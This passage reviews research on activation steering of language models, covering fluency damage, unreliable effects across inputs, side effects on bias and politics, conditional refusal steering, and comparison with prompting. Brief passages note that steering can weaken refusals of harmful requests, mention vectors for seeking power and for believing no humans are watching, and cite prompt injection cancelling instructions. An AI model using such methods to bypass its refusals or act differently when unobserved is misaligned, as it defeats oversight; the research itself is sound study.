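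To deal with looping outputs, they graded an output only if its generation entropy was above 2.0, and they discarded any in-context vector for which fewer than 60% of the outputs passed. This removes the worst loops, but the percentages in the table describe only the outputs that remain.

In the worst case, if only 60% of the detoxified outputs passed the filter and 96.2% of those were safe, then 58% of all outputs were both safe and free of severe repetition. That is lower than the 67.2% of outputs that were safe without steering. The same calculation for sentiment gives 52%, still more than twice the unsteered 23.8%. So the improvement in sentiment is fairly secure, but whether steering improved detoxification depends on how many outputs the filter removed.

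The filter also doesn't measure whether the output preserves the meaning of the input, so the cheerful version of the car rental complaint passed and counted as a success.

### Attention heads, layers and tokens

Brumley and colleagues' explanation is that a few attention heads carry out an exact task, while changing style depends on much more of the model. A function vector contains only the outputs of selected heads, so it would capture the exact task but miss most of the style. An in-context vector comes from whole hidden states, which reflect broad changes in style but may not contain an exact mapping from inputs to outputs in any single direction.

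The researchers' measurements partly support this. For each task, they added up the causal indirect effects of the 20 most important heads. Function vectors worked well on tasks with a high total, such as capitals, and poorly on tasks with a low total, such as detoxification.

But this measure may work poorly for style. It records how much a head raises the probability of the right answer, and a toxic sentence has many acceptable polite versions. If the measure is based on how a reference answer begins, that may be "I" or "The", which has almost nothing to do with politeness. A head could then matter for style and still have a small measured effect.

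The researchers also tried adding the function vectors at layers other than the usual layer 11 of 32. Using a middle layer improved performance on the style tasks by 10.36% on average, and using two middle layers improved it by up to 21.36%. Every such change worsened results on exact tasks. Adding the vectors at more than two layers began to degrade the text.

Moving the function vectors should not have helped if they contained no information about style, so some of their failure must come from where they were added. The explanation based on heads doesn't cover this. Brumley and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and suggest that the mechanisms for broad behaviours lie in later layers than those for exact tasks. Adding the vectors at two layers also makes the intervention stronger, so only the result for a single middle layer isolates the effect of location.

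Function vectors still score well below in-context vectors after being moved. Their scores in the table average 28% over the two style tasks. Even if the improvement of 21.36% means percentage points, moving them would raise the average to about 49%, compared with 46% without steering and 91% with in-context vectors. The vectors' location explains part of the difference, and the attention heads may explain some of the rest.

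The choice of tokens is another possible cause. Todd and colleagues designed function vectors to change only the last token of the prompt, while in-context vectors change every token. Steering one token may be enough to produce a one-word answer, but a long polite sentence may need steering throughout. This fits the GrAInS result, in which steering every token worked much better than steering only the last one. A cleaner test would add both kinds of vector at the same layers and tokens, with the same amount of tuning.

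### Tasks that are difficult for both

Both kinds of vector fail when the demonstrations define a new function instead of pointing to a familiar task. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a small GPT-2 model trained on sequences of inputs and outputs of mathematical functions. In the simplest case, the function is f(x) = w · x, and each prompt has a new random w that the model must infer, so a vector for this task has to contain w.

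To test whether the vectors contained the function, Saglam and colleagues gave the model prompts longer than any in its training, which disrupts its in-context learning. Neither in-context vectors nor function vectors restored its accuracy. This doesn't prove that the vectors lacked the function, because the model also has to process positions it never trained on. But a vector can overcome that problem, since the researchers' own method, which uses gradient descent to learn how much weight to give each attention head, worked on the same kind of task.

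Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors on eight tasks with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every method used the same eight demonstrations and 32 examples for tuning. On simple tasks such as translation and capitalisation, earlier methods such as the task vector recovered much of the benefit of demonstrations. Fixed vectors failed when the answer required several steps of reasoning about the input.

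Xiong and colleagues trace this to the way attention mixes the demonstrations with the query. Demonstrations add something to an attention head's output, but they also scale down what the head takes from the query. A fixed vector can supply an average addition but can't scale down the query's contribution. Their method stores an average scaling factor and an average addition for each head, and it requires no training. It did better overall than the fixed vectors.

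## How much does steering damage the text, and why?

Steering usually makes text less fluent, and a stronger effect tends to cost more. Both patterns appear in the results for activation addition. Turner and colleagues used "Love" minus "Hate" to make two models less toxic as they continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

| Model | Steering | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
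|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | None | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT 6.7B | Activation addition | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| Llama 3 8B | Activation addition | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Steering lowered OPT's toxicity by 16% and raised its perplexity by 55%. It changed Llama 3 less, lowering toxicity by 5% and raising perplexity by 6%. Steered OPT was about as toxic as unsteered Llama 3, but its text had twice the perplexity.

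The same vector had larger effects on sentiment. The models continued film reviews, and the goal was a continuation with the opposite sentiment:

| Model | Change | Success, unsteered | Success, steered | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | Positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 8.95 | 24.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | Negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.38 | 20.95 |
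| Llama 3 8B | Positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.09 | 15.2 |

In two of the four rows, success rose by about 25 percentage points and perplexity rose by a factor of 2.5 or more. In the other two, success rose by 12 or 13 points and perplexity by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Some of the increase in perplexity isn't damage, because a review that turns from complaint to praise halfway through is surprising even if every sentence is well written.

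Competing methods look much worse in these tests, but Turner and colleagues copied some of the figures from earlier papers, which used different settings. One of the copied results is for PREADD-S, which steers by contrasting the model's predictions under different prompts. It changed 63.1% of OPT's positive reviews to negative, with a perplexity of 68.4. In the same copied results, OPT with an ordinary instruction had a perplexity above 50, compared with about 9 for unsteered OPT. An instruction is unlikely to make text that much harder to predict, so most of that gap probably comes from the different settings.

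The comparison between steered and unsteered reviews is more reliable because Turner and colleagues generated both themselves, but their frequency penalty may have hidden some repetition.

Adding the wedding vector barely changed GPT-2 XL's factual recall. The model had to complete sentences such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the answer is "water". The correct word was among its most probable predictions about as often with the vector as without it. The wedding vector is fairly mild, so stronger ones might do more damage, and Turner and colleagues didn't test reasoning.

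CAA also made open-ended answers worse at larger multipliers, and its reported cost on MMLU ranges from slight to 18 points.

### Invented facts, then repetition

Braun and colleagues studied this breakdown in summaries written by thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The source texts came from SAMSum, a set of about 16,000 short chats; NEWTS, a set of 3,000 news articles; and a collection of scientific papers. In most settings, a model summarised 250 texts.

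The researchers steered topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. Each vector was a difference in means over 100 pairs of texts, and they added it at middle-to-late layers with strengths from −5 to 5. These are average scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on news articles:

| Property | Strength −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chosen topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
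| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Topic and sentiment shifted steadily as steering strength increased. The readability vector made summaries simpler at strength 1, but at strength 2 their average difficulty rose again and the spread in difficulty doubled, which suggests that some summaries no longer made sense.

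Quality fell substantially in all the models beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that matched the property the vector was meant to produce, as in the summary that said Finnair received praise. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Sentiment vectors produced more invented facts than readability vectors did. This makes sense because a model can simplify an article without changing the events in it, but has to change them to make a summary of bad news cheerful.

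Steering for toxicity had the worst trade-off between effect and text quality. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, summaries steered for sentiment stayed about as close to the reference summaries as unsteered ones at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Summaries steered for toxicity got much worse above 1 but didn't become toxic until about 2, when they often repeated toxic keywords in a loop. Braun and colleagues think safety training keeps the vector from working until the steering is strong enough to break the text as well. Larger models' summaries stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged those of smaller models.

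Prompts alone hardly affected text quality, and combining them with steering gave the best trade-off between quality and steering effect. Shifting the average sentiment of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's text by about 0.5 took a strength of roughly 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 with a prompt for the same sentiment. The advantage shrank at higher strengths. Another test combined a prompt for complex language with a readability vector at a strength of −1. The 3-billion-parameter Llama then wrote that the United States was "precipitating a global economic calamity" by failing to raise its debt ceiling.

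### The curve

As steering strength increases, the target effect usually rises, peaks and falls, while fluency declines slowly and then collapses. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) measured both in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models with 7 to 34 billion parameters that generate text and images. They steered eight properties, including emotion, age and colour. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether each steered text or an unsteered one showed more of the target property. It also scored each text's fluency as 0, 1 or 2.

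Usable steering strengths differ between models, so Zeng and colleagues expressed each strength as a share of the largest one tested, which was 100 for UniAR and 25 for the others. The target effect in text peaked at 40% of that maximum. By then, fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of its unsteered level, and it collapsed at higher strengths.

The fall in the target effect is unlikely to come from the judge penalizing bad writing, because it was instructed that broken or repetitive text could still show the property. The collapse at the strongest settings is less informative, because Zeng and colleagues chose each range so that the top one or two settings would produce broken output. They also tested only five strengths in each direction, so the peak could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. The models always generated the most probable next token, which encourages loops even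 without steering.

Steering damaged images less than text. At 0.6 of the range, the target effect had passed 90% of its maximum and image quality was still about 90% of normal. An image can still look good with a few distorted patches, but a language model has to continue from any wrong word it writes.

Mild steering can do very little damage to the text. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* reports a test in which the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 50 questions about climate change. The vectors steered it towards values such as scientific accuracy or social justice, and were about 15% as long as the hidden states they changed. GPT-4o rated fluency at 4.16 out of 5 without steering and 3.98 with it. Average perplexity rose from 2.27 to 2.48. But the steering also had little effect. In a larger set of 200 questions, a judge thought the steered answer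 put more emphasis on the chosen value in 55.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect.

### States far from normal

Braun and colleagues suggest that high steering strengths push hidden states outside the range the model encountered in training, and that later layers then respond unpredictably. They didn't measure this, but simple geometry shows one way it could happen.

Suppose that two unrelated prompts give hidden states h₁ and h₂, and that h₁, h₂ and the steering vector v all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. After adding c·v to both states, their cosine similarity is

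cos(h₁ + c·v, h₂ + c·v) = c² / (1 + c²)

| Strength c | Similarity of each state to the vector | Similarity of the two states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

At c = 0.15, about the relative strength in the climate test, the states remain almost as distinct as before. At c = 5, they are nearly identical, so the next layer receives almost the same input whatever the prompt. Adding the vector at every token also makes the states at different points in a sentence alike. The model then has little information about what it has just written, so it predicts the same few words again. Real hidden states aren't perpendicular, but the tendency is the same.

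An experiment that raised the steering strength far beyond practical use fits this account. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) increased a single entry in the output of one attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat, using strengths from 10 to 100,000. As the strength grew, the model's next-token probabilities settled into a fixed pattern, which differed depending on the entry they increased.

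The damage depends on how the model's later layers respond to a change in activations, as well as on the size of the change. GPT-2 XL tolerated a random vector of the same length as its strong anger vector. Turner and colleagues also made a vector by subtracting the activations for spaces from those for the gibberish "fdsajl; fs", and it disrupted the text at about a tenth of that length. Arguably, this disruption was the vector's intended effect, since it was made from gibberish.

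### Does it help to keep the length the same?

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Several recent methods rotate the state towards the steering vector instead, which leaves its length unchanged. These methods are based on the assumptions that concepts depend on direction and that an unusual length harms the text. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested both assumptions on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

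Tests supported the assumption about direction. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, a linear classifier identified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 92.5% accuracy from the full hidden state, 92.4% from its direction alone and 53.4% from its length alone. Results for truthfulness and toxicity were similar.

To test the effect of length, they chose a target γ for the cosine similarity between the steered state and the steering vector. If r is the old length, v the steering vector scaled to length 1, and q the direction of the part of the state that is perpendicular to v, then rotation gives

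h′ = r·(γ·v + √(1 − γ²)·q)

A version with an extra factor β makes the rotated state longer or shorter. Addition can reach the same γ if c is set separately for each token. For a state of length 1 that starts perpendicular to v, these are the results at γ = 0.7:

| Method | Part along the vector | Everything else | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Rotation with β = 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
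| Matched addition (c = 0.98) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

All three states point in the same direction, so any difference in the output must come from their length. At low γ, the methods did about equally well. At γ = 0.7, ordinary rotation did the most damage, with much higher perplexity on Wikipedia text and lower MMLU scores than matched addition. Making the rotated state 1.2 times as long reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the target effect varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. The factor of 1.2 was the largest tried and gave the lowest perplexity in every test at this γ, so an even longer state might do better.

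Matched addition did less harm than rotation, which counts against the idea that unusual length is what breaks the text. Rotation keeps a state's length exactly right, while matched addition makes it 40% too long. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, that is about three standard deviations from normal, because the lengths of states for generated tokens have a standard deviation of about 12.5% of the average.

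Aparin and Gaintseva argue that if a state's length can't grow, expressing the concept strongly leaves less room for other information the model needs, as in the third column of the table. But each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so the next layer receives practically the same input from all three states. The difference has to arise when that layer adds its output back to the state. The output is the same size in each case, so it changes a long state less than a short one. Perhaps a longer state helps because it limits the influence of layers whose input is distorted.

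The rest of the state matters too. When Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length and γ fixed and turned the remaining part, q, in other directions, perplexity rose in almost every case. It rose least for random directions and most for directions along which hidden states normally vary a lot. These high-variance directions probably contain information that the model uses.

Rescaling each steered state to its original length doesn't always have a large effect. When Aparin and Gaintseva added this step to ordinary CAA, which uses the same c for every token, perplexity and the target effect changed little. This weakens one possible explanation of the *GrAInS* results, that in-context vectors preserved MMLU scores because the method rescales states.

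The first token of the prompt may partly explain why length mattered so much for rotation and so little for CAA. In Llama and Qwen models, its hidden state can be far longer than the others, so adding a fixed vector barely turns it, while rotation to a fixed γ turns it as far as any other state. Another method, which turned every state by the same angle, also caused high perplexity despite preserving length. Turning the first token's state may be especially harmful, which would fit this result, but the experiments don't isolate that token.

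Rotation therefore does not reliably repair the damage from strong steering. The results cover only one layer per model, three quarters of the way up, and only vectors made from a difference in means, so the best length could differ at other layers or with other kinds of vectors.

### Adding the vector again and again

A vector added at every token has more chances to damage the text than one added at the start. It changes each new state directly, and attention also brings in the effects of earlier additions. The words already generated reinforce the steering too. After writing "great food", even an unsteered model would be likely to write more praise, and the vector makes that more likely still.

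The evidence for this explanation is indirect. GPT-2 XL stayed coherent with a very strong vector added at the first few tokens, while in-context vectors, which are applied at every token, made Llama 2 less fluent. But these experiments also used different models, vectors and tasks.

Steering fewer tokens can also weaken the target effect, as it did in *GrAInS*. Stopping the steering after the first sentence, or weakening the vector as the text grows, might preserve more of the effect, but would require choosing a strength for each stage of the answer.

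### Vectors that mix several concepts

A vector for one property often contains others. When Braun and colleagues steered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 towards toxicity, its summaries also became more negative, as toxic text usually is. The sentiment vector didn't make the summaries noticeably more toxic; negative text is often polite.

Overlap between vectors can be measured before generating any text. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering* compares vectors for four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the interests of future generations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. If two vectors of length 1 have a similarity of 0.8, adding one also moves the state by 0.8 along the other.

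The paper's correction subtracts the overlap. Take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which have a similarity of 0.8. To move the state by 1 along d₁ and by 0 along d₂, one adds

2.78·d₁ − 2.22·d₂ = (1, −1.33)

The corrected vector's dot product with d₁ is 1, and with d₂ it is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. For any number of vectors, inverting the matrix of their dot products gives the coefficients without training. The corrected vector has length 1.67 instead of 1, so the correction could harm fluency by making the steering stronger.

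In the climate test with Llama 3.2 3B, it didn't:

| | Original vectors | Corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|
| More emphasis on the chosen value | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| More emphasis on the other values | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| Fluency out of 5 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average perplexity | 2.48 | 2.60 |

One question was how to get a landlord to install better insulation. A vector for accuracy led the model to talk about cost savings and property value. With the correction, it recommended checking the attic and walls, taking photographs and measuring the insulation's R-value, a rating of how well it resists heat flow.

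The correction worked mostly by reducing emphasis on the other values, which the original vectors hadn't raised above chance on average. Fluency hardly changed, so overlap seems to explain answers about the wrong subject better than it explains broken sentences. The intervention was mild, though, and overlap could matter more at higher strengths.

Feng and colleagues look for mixed effects within a single vector. They found that some entries of an attention head's output help with a task while others make it worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B Chat had these accuracies:

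| What the researchers steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.52% |
| All 128 entries of one attention head | 73.70% |
| The best single entry they tested | 74.53% |

Changing four helpful entries together worked even better, and including two harmful ones lowered accuracy. But the single entry was the best of about 32 tried, so its lead of 0.83 percentage points may partly be luck.

The full method, AUSteer, chooses entries by counting how often each one is higher in the positive text of a contrast pair and how often it is lower. Entries that differ most consistently get the strongest steering. AUSteer also multiplies each selected entry instead of adding a constant, so the change depends on the current input. On reasoning, mathematics and open-ended writing, it changed at most 100 entries and outperformed methods that change hundreds or thousands. The BoolQ experiment, however, measures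 whether a short answer is correct, so it can't show whether steering fewer entries prevents repetition in a long text.

A weaker vector combined with an instruction is a simpler repair, and its effect on fluency is easier to check. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* tested this on 100 of the climate questions with the corrected vectors. The net effect below is the percentage for the chosen value minus the average percentage for the other values:

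| Method | Net effect, in percentage points | Fluency out of 5 | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 4.15 | 2.19 |
| Instruction only | 17.1 | 4.03 | 2.32 |
| Vector only, full strength | 12.9 | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Instruction and vector, half strength | 27.7 | 3.99 | 2.49 |
| Instruction and vector, full strength | 37.3 | 4.01 | 2.79 |

At half strength, the combination had more than twice the net effect of the full-strength vector, with almost the same fluency and perplexity. Using the combination at full strength added another 10 points and worsened only perplexity.

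## Does a vector work on every input, and what else does it change?

The 55.2% in the climate test is an average over 200 questions, so it doesn't tell a user what the vector will do to the next question. Very different vectors can have the same average. In this invented example, three vectors act on ten questions with two possible answers, and the changes are in the log odds of the wanted answer:

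| Vector | Change on each question | Average change | Questions that move the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 on all ten | +1 | 0 |
| B | +5 on two, 0 on eight | +1 | 0 |
| C | +3 on six, −2 on four | +1 | 4 |

Suppose we test three steering vectors on ten questions, and without steering, the model has a 50% chance of giving the wanted answer to each. Vector A makes the wanted answer more likely than not on all ten questions, B on two, and C on six. On the other four questions, C lowers the probability of the wanted answer to 12%. Increasing the steering strength doesn't fix this. If the effect is proportional to the strength, doubling the strength pushes the model twice as far from the wanted answer on those four questions.

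### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They made CAA vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as seeking power, being interested in science or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. They tested the vectors on held-out questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

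For each question, they measured the model's preference as

m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the score that the model turns into a probability. They computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. A negative slope means that the vector does the opposite of what it should.

Every behaviour had a wide spread of slopes, including negative ones. For several behaviours, almost half of the questions moved the wrong way. Some behaviours had two clusters of questions, sometimes with negative slopes in one of them, so the average slope described neither cluster well. The best layer for the worst behaviours was almost always the one Tan and colleagues used, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the weak results.

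Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was A and others when it was B, even though the examples used each letter equally often as the wanted answer. Balancing the letters keeps them out of the vector, but it doesn't make the model respond equally to the vector in both cases. For many behaviours, most of the variation remained unexplained.

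Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts. To test a vector for the belief that no humans are watching, for example, they told the model that humans were watching, either in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) or in front of the question. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer. The rank correlation between steerability with the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, the vectors had a weaker effect on average with the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

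The vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar failure rates for 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

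In a thesis extending this work, Braun found that vectors made from the seven different types of prompt tended to do well on the same behaviours, but often not on the same questions. So when one vector steers the model the wrong way on a question, another vector for the same behaviour may steer it the right way.

### Predicting which behaviours a vector can steer

Two properties of the examples help predict how well a vector will work. One is how closely the differences between paired activations agree in direction. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i, and v is the average difference, then

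agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the agreement is 0.32. All four differences are equally long, but the second average is a third as long as the first because more of each difference cancels out.

Braun found this kind of cancellation in Llama 2. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, these ratios correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even the most steerable behaviours were far from having one direction that fitted every pair.

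The other property is the separation between positive and negative examples. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure it with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

Each variance is a total over all entries of the hidden state. The ratio is high when the two averages are far apart and the examples cluster closely around them.

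They tested CAA vectors for 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated how strongly several measures correlated with steerability across datasets and layers:

| Measure | Correlation with steerability |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Agreement in direction | 0.63 to 0.82 |
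| Manifold capacity, a more complex measure of separation | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Number of dimensions that the differences effectively occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 when the researchers controlled for either the layer or the dataset. This is strong enough to be useful in practice, since a user can calculate the ratio before generating any text.

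Some of the correlation may come from the vectors' lengths, because a longer vector has a stronger effect at the same multiplier. Low agreement shortens the vector, so it would reduce the measured effect even if the direction were right. But length can't explain why a vector has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Braun and colleagues found fewer such inputs for behaviours with high agreement or clear separation.

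High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering either. When Braun put instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour before the questions, agreement between the differences was much higher, but the vectors didn't work better overall. Every pair contained the same two instructions, so the agreement probably reflected the instructions as well as the behaviour. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours with the same type of prompt than for choosing between prompt types.

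These results are evidence against the assumption that every behaviour has a single direction. Some behaviours come close enough to having one that an average works, but the differences for others point in many directions, and Braun concludes that one constant vector is too simple for these. Alternatively, the questions in a dataset may mix several behaviours, each with its own direction, or the examples may be too poor to reveal the right direction.

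One test in the thesis is only weak evidence that a better direction exists. Trained classifiers found directions that separated the positive and negative examples almost completely, even for behaviours that were difficult to steer. But the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 hidden states used to train them, and each state has 4,096 entries. With more entries than examples, a classifier can separate almost any two groups, so we can learn little from this result about how the model represents the behaviour.

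Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known direction to find out what their measures detect. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the average difference matched that direction, which supports the idea that the ratio indicates whether averaging has found the right direction. This test can't show that real behaviours have such a direction, because the researchers built one into the data. They also note that their results from real models are correlations, and that all their tests used multiple-choice questions.

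Steering is also unreliable when models write free text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* covers 1.42 million steered responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, across 150 concepts and 50 prompts. With DiffMean vectors, 16 to 22% of the responses showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. These rates are low partly because they include responses steered too weakly or too strongly. Steering succeeded 9 to 12% of the time for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, and 21 to 30% of the time for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question.

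The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. The researchers compared the steered and unsteered hidden states at several layers during the first six generated tokens, and trained a classifier on these comparisons to predict whether a single attempt at steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. These predictions can help only if some strength works. The classifier's average F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of cases it finds, was about 0.72 out of 1 for DiffMean on new concepts.

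### Changes in other behaviours

A vector can move every input in the right direction and still change behaviour that the user wanted to leave alone. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measures such side effects with a benchmark first released as SteeringControl. It tests five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: CAA, two others based on a difference in means, and two based on principal components.

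The benchmark has 18 datasets in nine areas. Two concern bias and two concern hallucination, which can mean contradicting a text in the prompt (intrinsic) or inventing facts (extrinsic). The others are refusals, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviour, which includes sycophancy and favouring certain brands. The researchers steer one behaviour and calculate the spillover to the other areas:

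spillover = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If one score rises by 10 percentage points and another falls by 10, their average change is 0, but the spillover is 10 because squaring prevents the two changes from cancelling. An improvement also counts as much as a decline of the same size, so a high spillover means that the model has changed, not necessarily that it has become worse.

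Siu and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each method. In their standard setting, they discarded any combination that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Social behaviour and moral and political judgement still changed by more than 10 percentage points on average in Llama and by about 5 in the other models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points. The largest deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%.

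Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 28% to the left in Gemma and up to 25% to the right in Llama, so a user can't assume that a side effect found in one model will be the same in another. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

In Llama, CAA and a method based on a principal component both improved the score for extrinsic hallucination by roughly 50%, but CAA made intrinsic hallucination worse while the principal-component method reduced it. The two methods also used different prompts and changed different tokens, so we can't tell whether this difference came from using a mean instead of a principal component.

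Siu and colleagues suggest that spillovers occur because models store many concepts in overlapping parts of the hidden state, but they didn't test this hypothesis.

### Steering only some inputs

One response to these problems is to steer only when the input calls for it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which uses a second vector as a switch. The ordinary steering vector v makes the model refuse a request. The condition vector u represents the kind of request that it should refuse, such as one for hate speech. The steered state is

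h′ = h + g·c·v

where g is either 0 or 1. To set g, CAST projects the hidden state onto u, which keeps only the part along u, and calculates the cosine similarity between the state and this projection. If the similarity is above a threshold θ, g is 1.

For example, take u = (1, 0) and θ = 0.6. The state (3, 1) has the projection (3, 0) and a similarity of 0.95, so CAST steers, but it does not steer the state (1, 3), which has a similarity of 0.32. The actual method also applies a nonlinear function to the projection, and at some layers it instead steers when the similarity is below the threshold. Once the condition is met, CAST adds the vector for the rest of the response.

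With ordinary steering towards refusal, the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 Chat refused even to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST, the model answered, although it listed the European Union as a country. It still refused to write a story that romanticised suicide.

Siu and colleagues tested the same kind of switch with other vectors. When they stopped discarding settings that changed ordinary predictions too much, steering against hallucination became more effective, but spillovers often more than doubled. Adding the switch reduced the spillovers, and the target effect stayed about as strong or became stronger.

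The switch worked poorly for bias. Prompts about bias resembled the ordinary instructions used to set it up, so the switch often turned steering on when it shouldn't have. In Qwen, reducing one kind of bias could increase another. In Llama, steering against intrinsic hallucination increased bias and worsened moral judgements, even with the switch.

CAST also needs more preparation than a single vector. For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or an agreement to make 10,000 contrast pairs. For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts and matched each one with a harmless instruction. They then searched for which layer and threshold to use and whether to steer above or below that threshold. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, so the main work is finding examples that represent the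 inputs the model will receive.

*PatchBench* (2026) describes choosing these settings by their F1 score on a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts. The balance between the two kinds matters because it affects what share of the steered requests are harmful. Suppose a switch detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly reacts to 5% of harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, 95% of those it steers are harmful. If only 100 out of 10,000 are harmful, it steers 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so about 16% of those it steers are harmful.

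A switch decides only whether to add the vector, so it doesn't help with an input that the vector moves the wrong way. Some other methods adapt the intervention itself. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes SADI, which calculates a new steering vector from each input and applies it only to the parts of the hidden state that differed most between contrasting examples. It also describes a version of angular steering that rotates a hidden state only if the state points partly towards the target direction. This may avoid disturbing unrelated inputs, but the method wouldn't act on a state that points away from the target, even if the user wants to reverse the model's behaviour.

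## Do added vectors control a model better than prompts or fine-tuning?

A steering vector is only worth using if it does something that an instruction can't, since a user can simply ask for a more cheerful answer. Its clearest potential advantage is that its strength, c, can be adjusted continuously. A user can set c to 1.3 or 1.4, or make it negative, while wordings such as "cheerful" and "very cheerful" allow only a few rough steps. In practice, behaviour can change abruptly over a small range of c, which makes the control less smooth.

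A vector may also be harder to override than a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) points out that prompts are open to injection attacks, in which other text in the conversation cancels the instruction. Vectors save prompt space too, though caching and long context windows have made this less important.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered model's exact hidden states. This doesn't show that vectors can bring out behaviour that prompts can't, because different hidden states can lead to the same words. Akar's suffixes, for example, made models answer in German almost as often as the vector did.

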